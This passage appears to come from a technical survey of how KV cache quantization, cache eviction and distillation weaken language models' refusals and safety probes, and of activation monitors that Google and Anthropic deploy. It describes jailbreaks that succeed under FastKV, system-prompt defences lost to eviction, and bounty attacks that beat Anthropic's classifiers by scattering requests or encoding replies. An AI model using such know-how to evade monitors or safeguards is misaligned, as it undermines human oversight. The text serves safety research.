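Yi-1.5-9B is better evidence that a model can lose refusals with little change in perplexity. At 4 bits its perplexity also rose by 3%, but 26 replies changed from refusal to compliance and only about eight changed the other way. The net loss of 3.5 percentage points is larger than the 2.2 or so that chance would explain, although this is one of dozens of comparisons. At 3 bits the loss is unmistakable, as the refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while perplexity rose by 26%.

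### FP8 caches and speculative decoding

The most practical result comes from tests of vLLM's two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache, e4m3 and e5m2. E4m3 can represent every whole number between 8 and 16. E5m2 covers a wider range of magnitudes but can represent only 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 in that interval. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B 100 harmful requests on an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card. The model refused 99 with a 16-bit cache, 93 with e4m3 and 69 with e5m2. Of the 99 requests it refused with the 16-bit cache, it complied with 7 (7.1%) when using e4m3 and 30 (30.3%) when using e5m2.

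Unlike Mistral's 15.2%, these changes are almost entirely lost refusals, with only one reply, under e4m3, changing the other way. The results show that a standard setting can remove nearly a third of a model's refusals, but both come from the most fragile model in the study, so they don't show that FP8 caches are unsafe in general. ProbeX's probes stayed intact under an FP8 cache, so a monitor might still detect requests that the model has stopped refusing, though nobody seems to have tested probes and refusals on the same model.

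The researchers also used Qwen-2.5-7B as the target model in speculative decoding, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the draft model. They quantized only the target model's cache.

| Target's cache | Refusal rate | Draft tokens accepted | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.2% | 38.8% | 25.3 |
| 8 bits | 57.9% | 38.6% | 20.6 |
| 4 bits | 0.0% | 23.5% | 17.0 |
| 3 bits | 0.0% | 43.4% | 24.2 |

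Xu and colleagues note that acceptance and throughput stayed in a plausible range while refusals disappeared. At 4 bits, an operator who knew the usual figures would probably notice that speed had dropped by a third. At 3 bits, the operator would see no sign of a problem, because the acceptance rate was higher than normal.

The refusal rates come from only 19 prompts. The 16-bit figure is odd because the same model refused 94.7% of these prompts without speculation, and speculation should change almost nothing at temperature zero. The experiment's code or prompt format probably differed in some other way. The collapse at 4 bits is still credible because it also occurred without speculation.

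### Why a shared scale can erase a channel

Each position in a key or value vector is a channel. A few channels, the outliers, take much larger values than the others. Suppose that an outlier ranges from −7 to 8 and that all channels share one scale. Four bits give 15 steps, so each step is 1. In a channel with values between −0.4 and 0.4, every value rounds to 0 and the information is lost. If that channel had its own scale, its step would be 0.8/15 = 0.053, and no value would be off by more than 0.027.

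Xu and colleagues turn this into what they call the channel-geometry bound. Rounding with a step of Δ gives an average squared error of Δ²/12. If R is the largest range of any channel and R_c is the range of channel c, the step at b bits is R/(2^b − 1) with a shared scale and R_c/(2^b − 1) with separate scales. Switching to separate scales therefore removes this share of the squared error in the channels that refusal depends on:

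1 − (average of R_c² over those channels) / R².

The number of bits cancels out. For the quiet channel above, the share is 1 − 0.64/225 = 99.7%. If refusal depended on channels with 90% of the largest range, the share would be only 1 − 0.81 = 19%, because the shared scale already suits those channels fairly well. The Δ²/12 rule assumes that values spread over many steps, but the quiet channel's values do not. Calculating that channel's error directly, with values spread evenly over its range, gives 99.6%, so the conclusion holds.

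Rounding only Qwen-2.5-7B's keys to 4 bits eliminated 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values eliminated 0.6%. An operator could keep this model's keys at 16 bits, store its values at 4, and still reduce the cache's memory use by 37.5%.

Xu and colleagues also suggest why refusal might fail before perplexity rises. Perplexity depends on the whole vector, while refusal depends on a few directions. If those directions carry 1% of the average signal energy per dimension, the same noise is 100 times larger relative to their signal. They estimate the extra vulnerability at 100 to 1,000 times, but they inferred this range from the gap between refusals and perplexity and did not measure the energy. They did measure the error along the refusal direction in each model's most sensitive layer. It was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral, mostly because Qwen's total error was 4.5 times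 as large.

### Three failure modes and their repairs

The bound is hard to apply directly, because a developer doesn't know in advance which channels refusal depends on. Xu and colleagues estimate the effect from the model's behaviour instead:

1. Quantize one layer at a time to 3 bits with a shared scale, leave the others at 16 bits, and count the refusals that turn into compliance. The layer with the highest loss is the critical layer.
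2. Count how many layers cause substantial losses on their own.
3. Quantize the critical layer again, this time with a separate scale for each channel.
4. Calculate the per-channel reduction, PCR = 1 − (loss with separate scales)/(loss with a shared scale).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first layer alone cost 68.8% of refusals with a shared scale and 31.2% with separate scales, so its PCR is 54.5%. The PCR and the number of sensitive layers point to one of three failure modes:

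| Failure mode | How to recognise it | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers crush the channels that refusal needs | PCR above 70%, few sensitive layers | A separate scale for every 64 channels |
| Refusal depends on the outliers themselves | PCR below 30% | Critical layers at 16 bits |
| Damage accumulates over many layers | Many sensitive layers | The worst layers at 16 bits and smaller groups elsewhere, or more bits throughout |

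Models between 30% and 70% get a mixture of the first two repairs. For Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, using separate scales for groups of 64 channels reduced the loss from 91.8% to 2.7%, which recovered 97% of the lost refusals. Keeping Qwen-2.5-7B's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%. Protecting more layers doesn't always help, though. Qwen's loss was 0.6% with the first three layers at 16 bits, but 5.8% with the first four.

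The repairs work, but the theory behind them has weaker support. The lowest PCR of any tested model was 50%, so the second failure mode remains hypothetical. Gemma's PCR of 100% is based on three changed refusals. Yi-1.5-9B had a PCR of 50% and should have received the mixed repair under the rule, but its published result uses small groups alone.

Some repairs also take more memory than the paper indicates. The paper lists a 7% memory overhead for Qwen, but that is the share of layers kept at 16 bits. Each of those layers takes four times as much memory as it did before the repair, so the cache grows by 21%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the repair keeps 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3, an average of 9.1 bits per number. The loss after this repair is 6.9%, whereas a plain 8-bit cache would be smaller and would lose only 0.6%.

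An operator can also skip the diagnosis and use a better quantizer. KIVI, a published method that gives each key channel its own scale, cut Qwen's loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8% and Gemma's at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.9%. It didn't increase the loss in any test.

### Instructions that eviction removes

An eviction policy decides which tokens to delete from the cache, and can remove part of a prompt entirely. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps those that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that the last part of the prompt attends to most.

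*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five compression policies on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each system prompt contained a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, followed by a directive about how to answer. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to reveal its instructions.

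As the eviction policies deleted more tokens, the models generally kept following the directive but started to reveal it. The policies had deleted far more of the defence than of the directive. For example, suppose a 30-token defence comes before a 70-token directive, and StreamingLLM can keep 50 tokens. If it keeps the first four and the last 46, only four tokens of the defence survive, compared with 46 of the directive. At very high compression, the models revealed less again because too little of the directive was left to repeat.

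Reversing the order of the two instructions made the models worse at following the directive. K-Norm, which ranks tokens by the size of their keys, removed similar shares of both instructions but often deleted the wrong tokens, so removing tokens evenly isn't enough by itself. Chen, Geh and colleagues reduced leakage by removing an equal share of each instruction or by protecting chosen words, and the models still followed the directive nearly as well.

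These experiments did not include harmful requests. But an operator's safety rules are also instructions in a system prompt, and checking that the model still answers in the right format would not show that those rules had been lost.

### AnchorKV

In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) measured jailbreaks under KV cache eviction on Llama-3.1-8B. They started from FastKV, which processes every prompt token up to a chosen layer and only a selected share of them in later layers. That share was a quarter in their main comparison, so a probe on a later layer would have no activations for the other three quarters of the prompt.

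The attacks used AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write jailbreak prompts. Averaged over ten random seeds, FastKV raised the success rate from 44.0% to 50.6% when Llama itself wrote the prompts, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when another model, Mistral-NeMo, wrote them. Ni and Lao suggest that the jailbreak's framing attracts most of the attention, so FastKV drops the words that reveal the harmful request and leaves the later layers without enough evidence to refuse.

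Their remedy, AnchorKV, changes how FastKV chooses tokens. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt with the help of a language model, for example by changing "exploits vulnerabilities" to "detects and patches vulnerabilities". From these pairs they calculated a direction in the same way as a refusal direction, but using the keys in layer 15. They call it the harm anchor. It separated new harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996. AnchorKV then scores each token t as

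score_t = a_t − λ·ā·h_t,

where a_t is FastKV's importance score, ā is the average importance, h_t is how far the token's key lies along the anchor beyond a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With ā = 0.02 and λ = 10, a token with a_t = 0.03 and h_t = 0.2 gets 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01 and will probably be dropped. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest importance are exempt from the penalty.

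| λ | Attack success | Average score on long-document tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 68% | 47.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

The average task score was 49.2 without compression, so at λ = 10 the penalty lowers the score less than FastKV itself does. Very large penalties remove so much of the prompt's content that attack success rises again.

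The method fits poorly with Ni and Lao's explanation of the problem. If jailbreaks succeed because FastKV drops the harmful words, a penalty that drops more of them should make jailbreaks more successful. Attack success may fall because the later layers no longer have enough information about what the attacker asked for. That would still protect against the attack, but it isn't the same as preserving the model's ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests. The penalty could also damage replies to harmless requests that use similar words, which neither of their two measures would show.

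### Refusals without the usual phrases

Ni and Lao counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrases from a list that included "I apologize". A model can decline without using any of these phrases, for example by explaining why an act is dangerous and suggesting something else. Matching phrases misclassifies these soft refusals as compliance.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, tested whether eviction produces such replies. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, first with the full cache and then with only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword matching, but rose slightly when the same replies were judged by a classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench (99.0% to 99.5%) or by a small Llama model (95.0%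 to 95.5%). A human annotator labelled 56 replies on which the keywords and the HarmBench classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53.

The effect depends on the set-up. The table shows changes in the refusal rate from the full to the compressed cache.

| Set-up | Keywords (points) | Classifier (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 2,048 tokens of filler | −17.5 | +0.5 |
| Same, 512 tokens of filler | −3.0 | −1.0 |
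| Same, no filler | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| 2,048 tokens of filler, SnapKV | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | −57.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench prompts | −4.5 | −4.5 |

Losing the system prompt doesn't explain the change in wording, because the keyword rate fell by 20 points even when there was no system prompt to evict. On the official HarmBench prompts, both measures fell by 4.5 points, so some of the drop in refusals was probably real. The drop measured by the classifier is significant by itself (p = 0.035) but might not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

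These results cast doubt on AnchorKV's figures. Soft refusals could account for some or all of the rise from 29.9% to 63.2%, since keyword matching showed a larger change in Llama-3.2-3B where the classifier showed none. Soft refusals could also distort the improvement from the penalty. But SnapKV caused no keyword drop, and FastKV also selects tokens by attention, so the problem may be smaller with FastKV. Rescoring the replies from Ni and Lao's experiments with a classifier would settle the question.

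Chen, Geh and colleagues avoided this weakness by measuring how much of the secret text appeared in the reply. Xu and colleagues used a classifier whose labels matched the final human labels on 94% of 200 replies. Using the human labels instead changed the main results by at most 2 percentage points, so changes in wording don't explain the collapse of Qwen-2.5-7B.

Classifiers can make the opposite mistake and count broken text as a refusal. Quantizing only the keys in Llama-3.1-8B's cache to 3 bits appeared to remove 18 refusals, but quantizing the values too appeared to remove only eight. For the 16 prompts that differed in this way, replies averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys quantized and 76 with both quantized, and the short replies were largely garbled. Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache appeared to refuse 97% of safe prompts but only 10% of plainly harmful ones, which more likely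 means that the model was broken than that its behaviour changed consistently. The HarmBench classifier may have the same weakness, because its developers built it to recognise successful attacks and an incoherent reply isn't one. The compressed Llama-3.2-3B's 100% refusal rate could therefore include replies that neither refuse nor help.

Soft refusals may also have inflated some of Kadadekar's figures for quantized weights, but they can't explain the largest losses, which an automated judge found too.

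## Experiments on safety behaviour and monitoring after distillation

Quantizing a model or compressing its cache leaves the operator with an altered copy of the original, but distillation produces a different model, which doesn't automatically inherit the teacher's refusals or work with its probes. Developers usually start from an existing smaller model, which may already refuse harmful requests. Distillation can erase those refusals as well as fail to pass on the teacher's. (A student can also serve as the draft model in speculative decoding, where strict acceptance keeps its weaknesses out of the reply.)

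### Learning from text or from probabilities

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes replies to many prompts and the developer trains the student to predict those replies token by token. The loss for each token is −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote and q(y) is the probability the student gives it. This needs only the teacher's text. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models this way. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples generated by the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

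Distillation can also use the teacher's token probabilities. Suppose the teacher would refuse a harmful request with probability 0.7 and comply with probability 0.3. One written reply shows the student only one of these outcomes, while the probabilities show both. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution q is from the teacher's distribution p:

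KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)).

If the student refuses with probability 0.2, the loss is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.8) = 0.58. It falls to 0 when the two models agree.

Both methods are forms of fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. To isolate the teacher's effect, an experiment therefore needs a control student trained on the same prompts with the same settings but without that teacher.

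### Harmless data and chat templates

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller, already safety-trained models from the same families. The students trained on 11,435 harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. Control students learned from the reference answers alone.

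The experiments also varied the prompt template. A chat template wraps each message in markers that identify the speaker, while the plain format has only headings for the instruction and the response. All the student models in the table were tested with the chat template. Each figure is the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Student | Test | Before training | Fine-tuned, chat | Distilled, chat | Distilled, plain |
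|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Distillation in the chat template made every student less safe, but controls fine-tuned without a teacher lost about as much safety in four of the six comparisons. Distillation was clearly worse only on HarmBench, by 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma. That gap shrank when the researchers changed the loss to combine the KL divergence with its reverse, KL(q‖p), which lowered the HarmBench rates to 26.4% for Llama and 13.9% for Gemma, close to the controls. Most of the lost safety therefore seems to come from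 fine-tuning in general.

The plain format appears much safer in the table, and Budathoki and colleagues suggest using it for training when safety matters most. But students trained in it improved less at following instructions, especially Gemma and Qwen, which gained only 1 to 2 points, compared with 6 to 8 with the chat template. The protection also depends on how requests are formatted. When SORRY-Bench prompts were also in the plain format, the students trained in it complied with 41% to 58% of requests, up from 20% to 45% before training. Anyone who can send the model raw text could exploit this.

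Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose by 35.3 points when teacher and student both used the chat template, by 2.3 when only the student did, and by 0.9 when only the teacher did. This suggests that the combination of templates was the main cause of the damage, although the researchers attribute it mainly to the student's template.

Distillation in the chat template also moved the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 after training in the plain format. As with quantized models, a student could keep the refusal direction and still lose refusals. The Llama student trained in the plain format kept a similarity of 0.97, but its HarmBench rate more than doubled.

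### Safe replies that made students less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tested whether training a student on a safe teacher's replies to harmful prompts makes the student safer. They collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three students on them. They then tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. On this test, 3.1% of attacks against o1-mini succeeded.

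| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, but Llama's could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.73). Three student models with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

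The best-supported explanation is that a student may copy o1-mini's willingness to discuss sensitive topics without learning the limits of that willingness. A language model labelled 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" replies, which engage carefully with a sensitive topic such as controversial history or a risky role play. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training and more than halved the damage to Gemma's safety.

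However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the students only with their untrained versions, not with models trained on other text, so they can't say whether distillation did more damage than any fine-tuning with the same settings would have. All three students also got worse at school mathematics (Llama's score fell from 70% to 63%), which suggests that the training did some general damage. Comparing training on all replies with training on only simple refusals is a partial control, since the method was the same, but removing the other replies also meant less training. Neither attack success nor mathematics scores would show whether students trained on short refusals also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

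### Weakened refusals that pass through harmless data

A teacher with damaged refusals can pass on the damage without writing anything harmful. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning: a student trained on a modified teacher's output picks up the teacher's traits even when the text has nothing to do with them. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a weakened refusal gets through:

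1. They weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by steering their activations against the refusal direction, at several strengths.
2. Each steered model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The unsteered model answered the same prompts.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of answers, so teacher and student began with the same weights.
4. They gave every teacher and student 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies.

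The student trained on the unsteered answers is the control. The transfer ratio τ compares the student's loss of safety with the teacher's:

τ = (harmful rate of student − harmful rate of control student) / (harmful rate of steered teacher − harmful rate of unsteered teacher).

| Steering strength | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
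| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Qwen student trained only on answers to harmless prompts, but at the strongest setting it gave harmful replies to 60 of the 100 requests. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. With 100 prompts, the figures are rough (the 95% interval for 60% runs from about 50% to 69%), but the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

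The control student had the same prompts and training, which rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause, but doesn't show that the refusal direction in particular was responsible. To test that, the researchers would need a teacher steered just as strongly in a random direction, which they suggest as future work. They also note that subliminal learning may fail when teacher and student come from different base models, so their ratios may not apply to a small student from another model family.

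*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that use tools. Even after the researchers filtered the training data, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 20 points higher than in a control trained on data of the same format, though the result varied widely between training runs. The student's scores on general tests hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the problem.

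### Distilled reasoning models

The DeepSeek-R1 distillations are the best-known case of refusals getting worse. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model did worse than the original model on every safety test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested the whole series and also found that distillation reduced safety.

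These comparisons can't separate the teacher's influence from that of long fine-tuning on reasoning text. The teacher may well be part of the cause, since *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 itself answers a substantial share of unsafe prompts. R1 had a training stage that rewarded safe replies, based on 106,000 labelled prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no record of similar training for R1's students. Several of the students also started from base models that lacked the chat versions' safety training, so comparing these students with the chat versions doesn't show how distillation changed them.

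### Ways to keep refusals in the student

More safety training can restore safety behaviour lost during distillation. In the Chinese-language study, this training made the R1 distillations safer than the models they came from, with no notable loss of reasoning ability.

The choice of training text also affects a distilled model's safety. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on R1's safe answers still gave harmful replies. The reasoning before those safe answers was often the problem. Some of it did not identify the request as harmful, and some included dangerous details before the refusal. A filter that checks only the final answer would not remove these examples.

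If a teacher that refuses from the first word writes the training text, the student sees no examples of how to recover after starting to comply. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply instead, and the developer trains it towards the teacher's probabilities at each token. If the student begins "Sure, here is", the teacher can still give higher probability to words that turn the reply into a refusal.

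Shang, Zhang and colleagues (*Can Native Safety Travel?*, 2026) used this method with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher whose developers had built safety into its pretraining data. The student was an ordinary model of the same size, which then received standard safety training. Later fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the distilled student's attack success rate by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for a student that had received only the standard safety training. The distilled student scored 48.2% on general tests, while the teacher scored 27.4%.

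Shang and colleagues included two useful controls, training on text written by the same teacher and on-policy distillation from a teacher with only standard safety training. They report that the benefit requires both the special teacher and on-policy training. But their students were at least as large as the teacher. A company that distils to save money trains a small model from a large one, and these results don't show how well refusals survive in that case.

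### Moving a probe to a student of another width

The teacher's probe has too many weights to use on a student with shorter activation vectors. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the teachers in the template study, has activation vectors of 3,584 numbers, while its student Qwen2.5-3B has vectors of 2,048.

Equal width wouldn't be enough for a probe to transfer between models either. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, and the probes did no better than chance. Separately trained models use the positions in the activation vector differently.

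The straightforward solution is to train a new probe on the student, which requires a few hundred labelled prompts, a choice of layer and a new threshold. Choosing the layer may take some care, because *UpSafe°C* (2025) found that searches for the layers most important to safety gave less consistent results on distilled models than on the instruction-tuned originals. The old labels remain valid if they describe the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. If they describe the model's behaviour, such as whether it complied, the student has to answer the prompts and someone has to label its replies.

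If the labelled prompts are private or gone, the operator can try to convert the old probe. The method resembles Duan's repair for fine-tuned models, but the two models can have different widths. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* writes the map from new activations to old ones, again fitted on unlabelled text, with a matrix M and a constant vector c:

h_old ≈ M·h_new + c.

The old probe's score is then w·(M·h_new + c) = (Mᵀw)·h_new + w·c, so Mᵀw is a probe of the right size for the new model. Suppose the old model's activations have three numbers and the new model's have two, and M turns (a, b) into (a, b, a + b). An old probe with weights (1, 2, 3) then becomes a new one with weights (4, 5). For the new activation (2, 1), the converted probe gives 4·2 + 5·1 = 13. The old probe gives the same score on the estimated activation (2, 1, 3), since 1·2 + 2·1 + 3·3 = 13.

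Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance when converted between models from three families. Alpman and Altun (2026) got better results in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* by letting M rotate the activations but not stretch them. They used 600 ordinary sentences and six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, converted probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for probes trained on the new model. Conversion worked best for probes based on the difference between the two classes' average activations. Ordinary logistic probes caught only 51% after conversion. Probes for sycophancy, which depends on the model's own behaviour, also lost more accuracy, partly because the models behaved differently on the same prompts.

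Alpman and Altun still recommend retraining the probe when labelled prompts are available. For unsafe prompts, a converted probe was only about as good as one trained on four labelled examples from the new model.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a probe can move from a teacher to its distilled student. Training the student on the teacher's output might help by making their activations more alike, but moving a probe from a large model to a small one may be harder than the reverse. In a test by Bakker and Louizos on general-knowledge questions, a probe using their angle method reached an AUROC of 0.948 when moved from a 1-billion- to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer into the 1-billion-parameter model gave near-chance performance, and even a probe trained on that model reached only 0.682.

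### Reusing a probe from the student's starting point

If the student began as an existing model, a probe trained on that model may be a better option for an operator than the teacher's probe. It has the right width for the student and may still work after distillation. Tsatsos (2026) tested this on four R1 distillations in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on the base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording, then applied them unchanged to the distilled models.

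| Base model | Probe on the base model (AUROC) | Same probe on the distilled model | New probe trained on the distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The old probes worked about as well as before, although distillation had rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probes' weights, where it can't affect their scores. The result held on a second set of prompts, where AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042.

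R1 distillations may therefore still represent harmful requests clearly even where they refuse them less often, so a probe could detect some of the requests they no longer refuse. Tsatsos didn't measure refusals, so confirming this would require testing the probe and refusals on the same prompts.

After distillation, the probe's old threshold is less dependable than the probe itself. The probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous with the base models, and on 38% to 68% with the distilled ones. An operator who keeps the probe should reset its threshold using harmless prompts like those the service receives. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms using harmless prompts from a different dataset, the actual rate was 31%.

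## Deployed monitors, their costs and the rules on served models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run activation monitors on models the public uses. Their published results cover conditions that small experiments leave out, such as prompts of nearly a million tokens, paid attackers, and customers who get worse service when a monitor is wrong.

### Gemini's misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues developed their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google used the results when it added misuse probes to public versions of Gemini. They compared the probes with Gemini models that read and judged each request. The table gives error rates for a simple linear probe, the probe they selected (which averages within short windows and reports the highest average), and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

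| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
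| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On very long prompts, averaging over all tokens made the linear probe miss nearly every attack. The selected probe caught 97% of these attacks even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

In Kramár and colleagues' detailed results, their probe performs about as well as language models, although they describe it as better. They put its cost at more than 10,000 times lower. On a combined error score that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the selected probe scored 2.64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the cheaper Flash Lite 3.71%, all with wide uncertainty ranges. They warn that their techniques do little against an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

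A cascade uses both kinds of monitor. The operator sets a lower and an upper threshold for the probe's score, say 0.2 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which implies that it sent on only about 2% of prompts. Sending on more prompts than the best setting did made the results worse, presumably because the language model then overruled the probe where the probe was right.

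### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic first used separate language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of inference. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to reuse the main model's computation.

The best probe in Anthropic's study keeps a running average of the token scores, giving half the weight to the newest token, and reports the highest value the average reaches. Token scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 produce running averages of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.69, so one suspicious token raises the result less than two in a row. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses between 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier worked about as well as a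 separate model that uses 25%. Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential, so its compute figures (0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer) are only illustrative. Nobody had yet attacked these detectors directly.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports attacks from a bounty programme in which participants tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They beat the older classifiers by scattering a harmful request across harmless text, or by having the model write in a code that made no sense without the prompt. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and the reply together, and then worked on reducing the compute it needed.

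| System | Compute (older system = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Refused on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

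The last system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month of trial operation on real traffic, the probe scored every exchange and sent about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a probe score that indicates moderate suspicion. The probe and classifier complement each other because they make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers.

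Unlike a prompt-only probe, such a probe has to score every token as the model writes it, even though each training label covers a whole exchange. Harmful exchanges usually begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would push the probe to give intermediate scores to any such beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in training. The probe can then give the opening of a harmful exchange a low score without a penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange.

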